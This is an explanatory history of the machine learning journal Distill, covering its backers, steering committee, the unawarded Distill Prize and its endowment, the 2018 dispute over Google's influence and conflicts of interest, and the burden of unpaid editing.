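# Who backed and governed the machine learning journal Distill

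## The 2017 launch, its backers and the steering committee

Distill was an online, peer-reviewed machine learning journal that published from 2016 to 2021 and was known mainly for its interactive diagrams. Its founders and first editors were Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at Google Brain, one of Google's artificial intelligence research groups. On 20 March 2017, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research announced their support for the journal. The publisher of record was the Distill Working Group, which Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* identifies only as a group of machine learning researchers, most of them in San Francisco.

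The first articles came out about six months before the announcement. Distill numbered its issues by calendar month, so its first, from September 2016, was Volume 1, Issue 9. Its catalogue has four articles from this early period, on attention (a technique that lets a neural network focus on parts of its input), t-SNE (a method for plotting complex data), checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images, and a neural network that produces handwriting. Olah or Carter worked on three of the four. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive who wrote The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018), found it odd that the journal had issues older than its own announcement. The editors explained in Distill (2018), an update on the journal's first year, that they had run it informally for several months before the launch.

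### Research debt and the case for a journal

Two days after the launch, the journal published *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), which gave the founders' reasons for starting it. The title adapts "technical debt", the programmers' term for problems left for later when software is written quickly. A field builds up research debt when its members publish results without explaining them well. Either the writer works to make an idea clear, or each reader has to work to understand it. Olah and Carter called this work interpretive labour, and defined research debt as the accumulation of interpretive labour that nobody has done.

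They gave the argument a rough mathematical form. In a field of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work, each spends some effort *a* on explaining their own ideas, however many people read the result, and an effort *b* on understanding each colleague. The load on one person is then roughly *a* + *bN*. The second term hardly matters in a group of five, but it is far larger than the first in a group of thousands, where a writer who explains more carefully (a higher *a*, a lower *b*) saves the field far more time than the writing takes. Olah's blog posts had more than 100,000 readers on average, so saving each reader one second saved nearly 30 hours per post. When the load gets too heavy, researchers retreat into narrower specialities and the field breaks up.

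The founders thought bad prose was only part of the problem. Often nobody had digested the idea, or at least not in public. A good explanation might need a new notation or a new way of picturing the idea, and finding one could take as much skill as the original discovery. So the problem could not be solved by relying on a single textbook author to rework every idea in a field, or on assistants without research expertise.

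Few researchers did this work. Olah and Carter believed that plenty of researchers wanted to explain things but had no career path, no training and few role models. They thought the underlying problem was status, because colleagues did not regard explanation as a real research contribution. They gave little weight to the cynical explanation that some people gain by making their results look difficult. They based this diagnosis on their own experience and on what other researchers told them, not on a survey.

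Olah's experience does fit it. In a farewell post on the personal blog colah (2017), Olah reported more than two million reads, and some of the articles had become standard references in university courses. Olah still felt that the work was somehow illegitimate and had come to worry about spending so much time on it. Olah had readers but lacked academic credit, which a journal, unlike a popular website, could in principle supply.

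Machine learning conferences and journals published PDF files, which cannot hold a working interactive diagram. Researchers who built something interactive therefore often wrote a second, conventional paper about it to get credit, a practice that Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* criticises as a waste of effort and attention. Blogs could show the diagrams, but Olah wrote that the owner of a personal blog gets most of the credit, and that a company's blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere and tends to play down the individual authors. Distill would list authors and their affiliations at the top, as a traditional paper does.

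Distill's rules allowed researchers to submit new results, explanations of existing research, datasets, software tools and, occasionally, non-technical essays. Reviewers considered scientific integrity and whether an article advanced discussion in the field, but they also judged how well it communicated. The editors warned authors that a suitable article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

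### What each backer gave

Each of the four organisations published its own post on launch day. Google's came from the founders. Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, wrote that they were launching the journal in collaboration with the other three organisations and called it "an independent organization", but did not mention money. Google's visible contribution was the two editors, whom it employed, although they later described themselves as volunteers who did the journal's work on top of their normal research jobs. There is no sign that Google formally assigned anyone to Distill. It did own the journal's web domain, according to The Scholarly Kitchen, which contributed to the 2018 argument over who controlled the journal.

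OpenAI, then a young research laboratory in San Francisco, gave the journal a public endorsement and a steering committee member. Two of its leading figures announced in a short piece, *Distill*, that Andrej Karpathy would serve on the committee and that Greg Brockman was helping to fund the Distill Prize, a planned annual award for clear explanation (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017). The money seems to have been Brockman's own, since Distill's list of the prize's funders includes him but not OpenAI.

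DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, described itself in its post as a contributing sponsor of the prize and named the post's co-author Shakir Mohamed as a member of the steering committee (Mohamed and King, 2017, *Distill*). Of the four organisations, only DeepMind put up money under its own name, and that money was for the prize.

The fullest account of the journal came from Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had set up a research arm, Y Combinator Research. Michael Nielsen wrote it as a research fellow there and a member of the journal's steering committee. In *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017), he explained what an interactive article could do, praised the founders and described the journal's place in the scholarly publishing system. He wrote of "considerable support" for the launch but listed no funds from Y Combinator.

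| Backer | Editors on its staff at launch | Committee member named in its post | Money for the prize | Recorded money for the journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Olah and Carter | None | None from the company | None |
| OpenAI | None | Karpathy | From Brockman personally | None |
| DeepMind | None | Mohamed | Yes | None |
| Y Combinator Research | None | Nielsen | None | None |

No known public record shows a cash grant to the journal itself. The closest is a $25,000 grant that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recorded in March 2017, but it went to the prize, which was legally separate from the journal. Companies seldom publish small payments of this kind, so the journal could still have received some. But it may not have needed much money, since its editors were unpaid and it had no printing costs.

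"Collaboration" overstates what OpenAI and Y Combinator Research did as organisations. Each provided a respected researcher and wrote a friendly post. The ties seem as much personal as institutional. Olah and Carter thanked both Nielsen and Brockman for commenting on drafts of *Research Debt*.

### Who sat on the steering committee

The launch posts settle three names, with their employers at the time: Karpathy of OpenAI, Mohamed of DeepMind and Nielsen of Y Combinator Research.

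Ian Goodfellow was a fourth member of the steering committee. In their 2018 update, Distill's editors thanked him for helping, as a committee member, to find independent editors for articles on which they had a conflict of interest. This is good evidence that he was on the committee by August 2018, and somewhat weaker evidence that he was on it in March 2017. The editors did not name his employer, and he moved from OpenAI back to Google Brain around the time of the launch, so it would be risky to count his seat as either company's.

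Two more names come from an outsider. Xavier Bruhiere, a data engineer, wrote in *Google Distill* (2017), an article for the technology publisher Packt two months after the launch, that Olah and Carter had put the committee together themselves. He gave two examples of its experts: Mike Bostock, the creator of the data visualisation library d3.js, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the New York Times. A reader who commented on Product Hunt's *Distill*, a listing on a site for new products, also had the impression that Bostock was involved, but this adds little. Carter and Olah's own description of the committee supports Bruhiere better. They said it included leaders from both machine learning and user interfaces. Karpathy, Mohamed and Goodfellow were all machine learning researchers, so somebody else must have represented user interfaces, and Bostock and Cox were obvious people to ask.

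Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, is reported to have been on the steering committee, but the evidence is even thinner and his membership is unconfirmed. He and six others wrote an article for Distill on feature-wise transformations, which let one source of information adjust how a neural network processes another, but this doesn't show that he helped govern the journal.

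The people involved described the committee's role differently. Carter and Olah wrote that the committee led Distill. Nielsen, who sat on it, called Olah and Carter the key people behind the vision and its execution, and wrote that the committee was there to support them. A committee that led the journal could have overruled its editors, which would have made its outside members a real check on Carter and Olah, both Google employees, whereas a supporting committee would have lent advice and reputation and left the decisions to the editors.

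Nielsen's version is probably nearer the truth. In Bruhiere's account, the founders chose the committee, which is how people usually recruit advisers. The rules Distill later published for new editors made each one responsible for publication decisions in their own subjects, without requiring the committee's approval. Anderson also considered Nielsen an adviser and the committee an advisory board. Carter and Olah may have meant only that eminent people supported the project. Still, a reader of Google's announcement could reasonably have concluded that the editors answered to someone, though there is little evidence that they did.

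### The claim to legitimacy

The founders wanted other academics to treat a Distill article as a proper publication, and they hoped the steering committee would help. A young researcher who spent months on an interactive article would have to defend it to a hiring committee that had never heard of the journal. Being able to mention Karpathy or Goodfellow would help, as would the endorsements that several of the best-known industrial laboratories had given the journal on the same day.

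Distill had an ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, and was registered with the Library of Congress. It joined CrossRef, which publishers use to give articles permanent identifiers that make them easier to cite and find. Its articles appeared in Google Scholar, which many academics use to count citations, and Nielsen expected this to help authors receive credit. The editors also published the reviews of accepted articles so that sceptics could check that someone had examined the work. The earliest articles were a partial exception, as the editors had reviewed them informally before they had an official policy.

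Anderson was unimpressed by the registrations. He pointed out in The Scholarly Kitchen that thousands of journals and magazines have an ISSN, and that getting one is a clerical step that is not evidence of quality. He was right, but the registrations still had a practical use. Without a permanent identifier and an entry in the citation indexes, even an admired article is awkward to cite and easy to leave out of a count, which was much of what had been wrong with publishing on a blog. The registrations made credit possible but did not guarantee it, and in 2021 the editors concluded that being a journal had not brought the recognition they had hoped for.

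Distill's other selling point was neutrality. Its rules for authors use the word narrowly, to mean that people from different institutions could publish together without one of them owning the venue. For example, an author at a university could write with someone at Google without the result appearing on a Google blog. This definition covers how authors share credit but leaves open whether the journal's management was independent of the company that employed both founding editors. The launch posts did little to separate the two questions, and DeepMind's authors, like Google's, simply called Distill independent.

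The editors also turned some work away because they wanted Distill to look like a real journal. From 2018 they would consider only articles that differed substantially from anything their authors had formally published elsewhere. They worried that researchers would otherwise see Distill as a place for blog posts accompanying papers, and that its articles would then count for no more than blog posts had before. Under the rule, authors could not write up a result for a conference and explain the same result in Distill without adding something of substance. The prize, by contrast, was open to good explanations published in any venue, as Brockman and Karpathy stressed at the launch, including the blogs and lecture courses that the journal could not take.

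## The Distill Prize and the money behind it

The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning is the only part of the project with a documented budget. Distill listed an initial endowment of $125,000 from five donors: Chris Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project. Brockman co-founded OpenAI, and Dean led Google Brain. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, also agreed to handle the prize's logistics.

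Two of the five shares are on record. Olah wrote on colah that he contributed $25,000, and Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, lists the same amount for its own share. Brockman, Dean and DeepMind gave the other $75,000. There is no known public statement of how much each of the three gave, and the launch posts by Brockman and Karpathy and by Mohamed and King mention no amounts. The natural guess is $25,000 each, since both known shares are exactly a fifth of the $125,000 total, but other splits are possible.

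The $25,000 from Open Philanthropy is a single grant that appears in two public databases. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists the *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* with the same amount and month, March 2017. Its entry credits the award to Open Philanthropy and includes the same five donors. Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures on where to give, so the money probably came from the foundation.

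Google was not a donor, although Olah and Dean worked there and DeepMind belonged to its parent company, Alphabet. If the five shares were equal, Olah, Dean and DeepMind together gave $75,000, or 60% of the endowment. Olah contributed personally, and Dean probably did too, since Distill listed him by name without his employer.

The $125,000 endowment would pay for twelve prizes at about $10,000 each. The donors can't have planned to fund the prizes from investment returns alone, as endowments usually do, because a 4% return would be $5,000 a year, or half a prize. They must have expected either to spend the fund down or to find more money later. The fund would last twelve years at one prize a year, but only four years at three a year.

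### Why the prize money was not the journal's money

The prize was legally separate from the journal, which neither funded nor awarded it. The $125,000 endowment was therefore for the winners, not for the journal's editing, programming or hosting costs. Including it in the total that backers gave Distill makes the journal seem much better funded than the record shows.

Open Philanthropy named the prize as the recipient of its grant, but the grant is easy to mistake for funding for the journal. Open Philanthropy labelled it "general support", a term grant-makers use for money that the recipient may spend as it sees fit. The launch posts also promoted the journal and the prize together. Carter and Olah presented the journal, the prizes and a set of tools for making interactive articles as three parts of one ecosystem, and DeepMind used the name Distill for all three.

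Olah wanted both the journal and the prize because he hoped that some people would make a career of explaining other researchers' discoveries, a role he called "research distiller". Good jobs existed for people who excelled at this, but the routes into them were unofficial and hard to see from outside, so starting out was a big risk. The journal was meant to bring academic credit, while the prize would reward the best of this work and could also reach people who did not want to publish in a journal.

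The separation also benefited the journal. DeepMind's researchers could submit articles to Distill, and by funding the prize instead of paying the journal's bills, the company avoided an awkward relationship with the editors who judged those articles.

It is less clear which legal body held the money. Open Philanthropy listed the prize itself as the recipient organisation and also committed to running it. There is no known public record of a company, charity or bank account in the prize's name, so the endowment may have been a set of pledges, or money that Open Philanthropy held for the other donors.

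### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Open Philanthropy explained its gift more fully than any other donor did. Daniel Dewey investigated the grant for the organisation, and Distill's staff reviewed the explanation before it was published. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, one of its main areas of giving. The case that a prize for clear writing would reduce those risks was fairly indirect.

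Its first hope was for a culture in which researchers fully understand how their systems work, which it expected to make undesirable side effects less likely. A researcher who has only a rough idea of why a method works will struggle to predict when it will fail. This is close to Olah and Carter's argument about research debt, but adds safety as a reason to reduce that debt.

Open Philanthropy also hoped the prize would help it find and meet machine learning researchers who could think and write clearly. It suspected that these researchers would be more open than others to thinking and writing about the risks of advanced AI, but it offered no evidence for this. Meeting them would have benefited Open Philanthropy itself, which helps to explain why a grant-maker would do the work of running a small prize, since whoever handles the nominations learns who the good explainers are.

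Finally, Open Philanthropy thought clear explanation might over time improve interpretability, or people's ability to understand what happens inside a machine learning system. It thought this could help to reduce the risks, but added that it was "not a major consideration". Although Distill went on to publish some of the best-known early research on interpretability, Open Philanthropy's money went to the prize, not the journal.

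Open Philanthropy also estimated that, without its funding, there was a 60% chance that somebody would have run the prize equally well, a 30% chance that somebody would have run it less well, and a 10% chance that it would not have gone ahead.

These figures give a rough estimate of the grant's value. If a well-run prize has a value of 1 and a less well-run prize has a value of *q*, between 0 and 1, the expected value without the grant is 0.6 + 0.3*q*. If the grant guarantees a well-run prize, it adds the difference, 0.4 − 0.3*q*. That gain is 0.25 when *q* = 0.5, and it ranges from 0.1 when *q* = 1 to 0.4 when *q* = 0.

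| Value of a less well-run prize (*q*) | Expected value without the grant | Value the grant adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (half as good) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 (just as good) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Open Philanthropy supplied a fifth of the money and could expect credit for about a quarter of the prize's value. That is a reasonable return on a small grant, but the contribution was hardly decisive. The estimate covers only how well somebody would have run the prize, not its size. Without the $25,000, the endowment would have paid for ten prizes instead of twelve, unless another donor filled the gap.

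Open Philanthropy may have valued its staff's time more than its money. It wrote that its help in administering the prize would be significant for Distill, but it is unclear whether the percentages account for that help. The larger weakness is that the calculation has to assume the prize would run well once funded, and Open Philanthropy published no estimate of how likely that was.

### The rules and Kent Anderson's criticism

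The prize was for "outstanding work communicating and refining ideas" in machine learning and adjacent topics. Distill planned to give prizes every year from 2018, with the number depending on how much outstanding work there was. Anyone could nominate another person, but not themselves, by emailing links to the work before 1 January. A prize committee would try to decide by the end of February.

The 2018 prizes were for work done before 1 January 2018, which on a plain reading included work from any earlier year. The work could have appeared anywhere, and the rules gave no preference to articles from the journal. The first committee therefore had years of blog posts, courses and articles from the whole field to choose from.

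Kent Anderson described the prize quite differently in The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2018, as part of a wider attack on the journal's claim to independence. In his account, Distill's advisory board would evaluate papers, and the best ones would win prize money for their authors. He doubted this could work when, by his count, nearly half of the authors were also editors. If he had been right about the rules, a small group would have been awarding $125,000 largely to its own members.

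He was wrong about who could win, because the rules had been public since launch day, 15 months before he wrote, and they admitted work from any venue. A Distill article would have had to compete with everything else in the field, so the proportion of editors among the journal's authors mattered much less than he thought.

Anderson may have been partly right about the judges. The rules mention a prize committee, which is not necessarily the steering committee that he called an advisory board. There is no known list of the prize committee's members, so the same people could have sat on both. The ban on self-nomination would not have prevented a colleague from nominating an editor. Olah's position would have been especially awkward because he was a donor to the prize, an editor of the journal and one of the best-known explainers in the field. A published list of judges and a rule for such cases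 would have addressed most of these concerns.

He was right that nobody had announced a winner, but he mistook the cut-off for nominations, 1 January 2018, for the date the first award was due. The target for decisions was the end of February, so the prize was more than three months late when his article appeared.

### Fifty-nine submissions and no recorded winner

The editors admitted the delay in August 2018, in their review of the journal's first year. They had received 59 submissions. To keep to the timetable, a judge would have had to assess one every day from 1 January to the end of February, weekends included. Several submissions were lecture series with many hours of material, so that pace would have been harder to keep than with blog posts alone.

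Distill had not expected lecture series and had no good process for evaluating them. The editors wrote that they still had none in August. It is hard to see how they could have found a simple one. A judge can read an essay in an hour and compare it with another essay, but would have to watch most of a lecture course to know whether it explains its subject well as a whole, even if several lectures are weak. The rules left the prize open to lecture series by setting no limit on venue or age, but gave the judges no obvious way to compare them with essays.

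The editors also blamed their own perfectionism and promised to balance it with speed in future. Their new target was Thanksgiving (22 November 2018), almost nine months after the original target. Even if they had met the new date, the deadline for the following year's nominations would have been less than six weeks away.

The editors wrote that "we" had received the submissions, had no process for judging them and had been too perfectionist about it. They may have been speaking for a separate committee, but the more natural reading is that they were doing at least some of the judging themselves. Although the journal did not formally award the prize, the prize seems to have depended on the same few volunteers, who were already struggling to keep up with the journal. This also supports Anderson's concern about the judges, though he was still wrong about who could win.

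It is also unclear what Open Philanthropy did as administrator. Handling logistics could mean only holding the money and sending cheques, in which case it would have had nothing to do until the judges chose a winner. The editors did not mention Open Philanthropy when they explained the delay.

There is no known record of a winner in 2018 or any later year, and the prize's page lists none. When the editors suspended the journal, Distill published a long account of what had gone wrong (Distill, 2021), which mentions neither the prize nor the endowment. The journal's overview page still advertises "$10,000 Prizes" next to the notice that Distill is on indefinite hiatus.

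Most likely, the judges never finished the first round and the organisers let the prize lapse. The committee may have awarded a prize quietly, but that would have been strange, because the point of the prize was public recognition and a winner would have had good reason to mention it.

Open Philanthropy could still have got some of what it paid for, because one of its reasons for the grant was to find people who were good at explaining machine learning. The 59 submissions were in effect a list of people whom others in the field thought good at this. It is not known whether Open Philanthropy contacted any of them.

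The fate of the $125,000 is unknown too. The donors may have taken their money back or agreed to spend it on something else. If the endowment consisted only of pledges, some donors may never have paid.

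## The 2018 dispute over independence and conflicts of interest

Two days after Distill launched, James Mullenbach (2017), a newcomer to machine learning, raised a worry about industry's advantage that returned in the later dispute over the journal. In *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, he liked the idea of the journal but thought companies were better placed than universities to use it, because they could buy more computing power and were more likely to hire people just to explain and visualise research. Better software might make an interactive article easier to build, but somebody would still need time to find the right analogy. Mullenbach also mentioned a fear that a clear explanation could "steal" citations from the original paper. Together, these worries suggest that a company with staff to spare could get the credit for a university's idea.

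Distill's early articles partly bear this out. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), an article on ways to see what happens inside an image classifier, had seven authors. One made most of the final interactive diagrams, and three others wrote most of the underlying software. The team thanked Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean for the supportive environment at Google Brain. But an author did not need a large team. Gabriel Goh was the sole author of *Why Momentum Really Works*, one of the articles that the editors held up as a model in 2018.

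### Kent Anderson's case

In June 2018, Kent Anderson asked in The Scholarly Kitchen whether Google had become a journal publisher. He wrote that Google owned Distill's domain, that all three editors worked at Google Brain, and that most authors worked there or elsewhere at Google. He could find no taxpayer number or founding document for Distill or the Distill Working Group. He thought the name "working group" suggested a unit of a larger organization, most likely Google. He emailed the editors and a member of the steering committee to ask why the journal existed, but nobody replied.

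Anderson contrasted all this with the claim at launch that Distill was "an independent organization". Carter and Olah made that claim on Google's research blog, in a post that gave their Google job titles. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* describes the working group in one line, without giving its legal form or listing its members, so it does little to settle the matter.

Anderson was probably right that Distill had no separate legal entity, since there is no known record of one. This does not in itself suggest wrongdoing, because volunteers can run a website without forming a company, and Distill had no payroll and no known income. But somebody still had to hold the domain, and Google, which employed both founders, was a convenient owner. Distill could therefore be an "independent organization" only in the sense that its editors made their own decisions. Anderson gave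 no example of Google interfering with those decisions, and none has come to light.

The domain also gave Google only limited power over Distill. In a falling-out, Google could have taken the website down and the editors would have lost a well-known web address, but they could have put the articles back online elsewhere. Distill's authors released their articles under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anybody republish them with credit. The source files were public on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and the Internet Archive kept copies.

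### What the author counts show

Anderson counted 26 authors on Distill's first ten articles. He found that 21 of them (81%) worked for Google: 16 at Google Brain, three at Google Cloud and two elsewhere in the company. He also found that 12 of the 26 (46%) were editors.

These figures count author credits, so anyone who worked on several articles is counted once for each. Of the 12 editor credits, Olah had six, Carter had five and Arvind Satyanarayan had one. Satyanarayan became an editor in May 2018, two months after his article came out, so 11 of the 12 credits went to people who were editors at the time.

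The bylines in Distill's catalogue also give a slightly higher total than Anderson's.

| First ten articles | Anderson's count | Count from the bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Author credits | 26 | 28 |
| Credits for Google employees | 21 (81%) | 21 to 23 (75% to 82%), if his 21 are right |
| Credits for editors | 12 (46%) | 12 (43%) |
| Different people | Not given | 15 |
| Editors among those people | 3 | 3 (20%) |
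| Articles with an editor as author | Not given | 7 |

The two missing credits make little difference. The editors look less dominant than Anderson suggested if we count people, but more dominant if we count articles, because Olah or Carter worked on seven of the ten. That is a lot even for a new journal, whose founders often have to write the first examples of the work they want to publish.

The founders' share of the articles later fell. Olah or Carter wrote or co-wrote five of the 18 articles and collections that the catalogue lists after August 2018. One of the five is a long series on circuits inside neural networks, so the count understates how much they wrote.

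Anderson's figures are good evidence that a small circle, mostly at Google, wrote the early journal, but much weaker evidence of favouritism. To test for that, he would have needed to know how many outsiders submitted articles and how many the editors turned down, and Distill did not publish those numbers. The founders may simply have recruited people they knew, who were mostly colleagues.

Anderson said Distill appeared to be a "house" journal, one that a company publishes mainly for the work of its own staff. When a reader commented that IBM and Bell Labs had published such journals too, he replied that those companies had put their names on them. If Distill was Google's journal, he wanted Google to label it that way. On authorship alone, the comparison was fair in 2018, although Distill was open to papers from outsiders and had already published some.

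### The motive that Anderson inferred

Anderson also theorized about why Google did not claim the journal. If it did, he argued, regulators and courts might treat Google as a media company instead of a platform, and it would face a publisher's legal liabilities. He called this a possible explanation in the article, but was more confident in the comments below it, where he wrote that Google "won't admit" to being a journal publisher. He had no internal document or statement from anyone at Google to support the theory.

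The theory isn't very convincing. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for most of what their users post, and a company doesn't lose that protection by publishing its own material. Google already published research blogs under its own name and had announced Distill on one of them. It seems more likely that two researchers started a side project with their employer's approval and never set up a legal entity for it.

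Anderson's practical advice is more convincing. He thought Distill should separate from the company where its editors worked and add an editorial board and a layer of management. A board with some authority over the editors would have addressed much of his criticism, but it would also have made more work for the volunteers who ran the journal.

### Stephen Downes and the 2018 readership figures

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, replied that Distill was already taken seriously and that scholarly publications were the ones that needed to adapt. Downes reported being absorbed in one of its articles for at least fifteen minutes before finishing the post. But Downes did not defend the journal's independence. After answering "no" to the question in Anderson's headline, Downes wrote that Google "does publish a fascinating journal called Distill", which concedes most of what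 Anderson was trying to prove.

Downes also dismissed The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. His criticism has some basis, since the Society for Scholarly Publishing runs the blog and Anderson had spent much of his career in publishing. But Owens, in *How Kent Anderson became a watchdog over the scholarly publishing industry*, portrays him as a critic who often investigated bad behaviour within that industry. The portrait is friendly because Owens relied heavily on an interview with Anderson himself. Anderson's background has no bearing on who owned the domain or who wrote the articles.

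In August 2018, Distill's editors published a review of its first year in the journal, which gave better evidence that people took Distill seriously. The journal had had more than a million readers and 2.9 million views. Some articles came with notebooks, pages of code that readers could run in a browser, and more than 6,000 people had opened one. The editors estimated that this was about 3% of those articles' readers, which implies roughly 200,000 readers.

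Distill had published 12 papers by then, and other researchers had cited each 23 times on average, according to Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard source of citation statistics. They added that the comparison was "somewhat unfair", because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish mostly influential papers.

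They were right to be cautious. Twelve papers averaging 23 citations have about 276 in total, so a single paper with 140 would account for half. Google Scholar also counts citations from a wider range of documents than Journal Citation Reports does, which makes Distill look better in the comparison. Still, the figures show that the journal had an audience, and Anderson had judged its momentum mainly by how few papers it published. The citation figures are not relevant to his complaint about who controlled the journal.

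### Conflicts of interest before August 2018

The editors did not mention Anderson in their August update, but they discussed the problem he had raised. They wrote that machine learning researchers who cared about interactive articles were a small community, and that many of them knew one another. The editors often had to bring in an independent acting editor, an outside researcher who handles a single submission when the regular editors have a conflict of interest.

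Until then, they had found these people through the steering committee. In at least one case Ian Goodfellow, the committee member they thanked for his help, did the job himself. In *Feature Visualization*, an article on making images that reveal what parts of a neural network respond to, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) thanked him for handling the review and wrote that they could not have published without him. Carter was not an author but had given feedback on the article's design. The founders evidently did not think it was enough for one of them to judge the other's work.

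Goodfellow was not a complete outsider either. He had returned to Google Brain by then, and he and Olah were two of the many co-authors on a paper about TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Even if he was fair, a sceptic such as Anderson would have seen a Google researcher deciding whether to publish another Google researcher's article.

The arrangements for the editors' own articles varied:

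| Article | Founders among the authors | Who handled the review | Reviews on the article's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | Olah | Ian Goodfellow | Three anonymous |
| *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) | Carter | Nobody named | None |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) | Olah and Carter | Justin Gilmer | Two signed, one anonymous |
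| *Activation Atlas* (2019) | Carter and Olah | Phillip Isola | One signed, two anonymous |

The second article in the table, Carter and Nielsen (2017), is an essay by an editor and a member of the steering committee. It does not credit any independent reviewers. The editors may have treated it as commentary, which Distill's later rules allowed them to publish without peer review if they marked it clearly.

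*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* named Gilmer as acting editor five months before the new rules, so the practice predated the written policy. Gilmer's papers from the time list Google Brain as an affiliation, so the problem with Goodfellow remained.

### The rules after August 2018

The editors wanted a system that did not require them to repeatedly trouble the committee. Anderson's article probably did not prompt the change, because he had noticed in June that the editors were already revising their review process and asking for comments. It may have made the conflict rules seem more urgent, though.

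Distill's new rules barred editors from any part in reviewing a paper they had written or could not judge objectively. The editors would then choose an acting editor from the relevant research community who was at arm's length from the authors. They recorded the choice in the review log, which became public if the article was accepted. Editors who merely knew an author could still handle the paper but had to disclose the relationship.

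The editor in charge of a submission decided whether it suited the journal, then recruited outside reviewers. Reviewers posted their comments in GitHub's issue tracker, a tool for reporting software bugs. Distill made this discussion public when it published the article. Readers could then raise further objections, and if the author did not address a serious one, the journal might display it in the article's margin. Reviews of rejected papers stayed private unless the authors shared them.

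*Activation Atlas*, by Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019), is an example of the new system. According to its acknowledgements, the acting editor was Isola, a computer vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Isola was less closely connected to Google than Goodfellow or Gilmer had been, so the new system could produce a more independent judge than the old one, at least in this case.

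### What the rules left open

The rules prevented editors from accepting their own papers and made it hard to hide who had decided instead. The public reviews added some protection, which is more than most journals offered.

This arrangement was weak because the editors chose the person who would judge their colleague. Even an editor with no conflict could unintentionally pick a sympathetic researcher, and the acting editor might hesitate to reject a paper by someone who could later decide on one of their own. Disclosure let readers spot a bad choice, but only after publication. Reviewers could also remain anonymous, as six of the nine did on the three reviewed articles in the table, so readers could not check those reviewers' ties to the authors.

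"Arm's length" was also vague, because Distill did not say whether it ruled out a colleague or a recent co-author. Review of Finance's *Conflict of Interest Policy* bars editors from handling papers by colleagues, relatives, former doctoral students or recent co-authors, and does not let the managing editor submit new papers. If Distill had applied the same standard to its acting editors, Gilmer could not have handled the 2018 article.

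A bigger gap in Distill's rules concerned papers by Google employees who were not editors. A Google editor could handle a Google colleague's paper after disclosing the relationship, provided that he or she could be objective, but the rules do not specify who decided that. Anderson's figures suggest that such papers were a large part of what Distill published in its first two years. The Journal of Accounting Research, which is based at the University of Chicago, faced a similar problem with its own university's staff. It has sent submissions from Chicago's faculty and doctoral students to guest editors since 2015, according to its *History of JAR policies*.

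Distill had a formal policy on internal submissions within 18 months of its launch, which was not unusually slow. The Journal of Accounting Research had no such policy until after new editors took over in 2011.

The editors hoped that conflicts would become rarer as their team grew. Their first recruit, Satyanarayan, brought expertise in data visualisation and interface design. But Anderson reported that Satyanarayan had been at Google Brain since 2017 and had just written an article with both founders. He could help run the journal, but he could not independently judge Olah's or Carter's work. In 2021 the editors acknowledged in Distill that even arm's-length editing had not stopped critics from seeing their articles as a kind of corruption.

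### The steering committee's documented powers

The new rules also reduced the steering committee's role. The regular editors now chose acting editors themselves, which left the committee with a role only in complaints. Anyone worried about plagiarism or misconduct could write to an ethics address, contact an editor, or approach a committee member individually.

No known document gave the committee the power to appoint or dismiss editors, overrule a decision to publish, hear an appeal or approve a change in policy. There are also no public minutes or signs of regular meetings. The committee could have had influence in private, especially as some members were more senior than the editors. Distill published no account of who answered to whom, whereas the Alignment Journal, a newer journal for research on making AI systems behave as intended, set out its organisational structure when it announced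 its advisory board.

This mattered most for complaints about the editors themselves. Distill said it was still establishing its procedures and would consult the policies of journals it respected and the recommendations of the Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that advises journals on misconduct. A complainant could bypass the editors and contact someone like Goodfellow or Nielsen, but the rules did not say what that person could do if the editors disagreed.

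## Unpaid editing, the 2021 hiatus and what came after

Distill's unpaid editors ran this review system and also helped authors improve their drafts, because they assumed from the start that most researchers lacked the design skills for the kind of article the editors wanted. They wrote in Distill in 2018 that this mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article.

The editors gave a similar figure in Distill in 2021, recalling that some early articles had taken more than 50 hours of their time. They had helped design diagrams, improve the writing and decide how to present the science. They compared the effort to writing a short article of their own, except that readers never saw who had done it.

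Distill had published 12 papers by August 2018. At 20 to 80 hours each, mentoring would have taken 240 to 960 hours, or 6 to 24 40-hour weeks. This range is a rough illustration of scale, not an estimate of the hours the editors worked. It overcounts by including many papers the founders had written themselves, and it leaves out the time they spent mentoring authors whose submissions never appeared, finding reviewers, maintaining the website and judging the prize.

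Even 960 hours over two years is only about a quarter of a full-time job. The $125,000 prize endowment would have paid for those hours at $130 an hour. That money was for prizewinners, but its size suggests the backers could easily have afforded to pay for the mentoring. No known record shows that any of them offered to, or that the editors asked.

### The end of the mentoring policy

In August 2018 the editors stopped offering mentoring as a standing policy. They were badly overworked, and some authors had waited a long time for an indecisive review. Under Distill's new rules, the editors would consider only complete articles and judge them as they stood. They planned to look for ways to help many authors at once.

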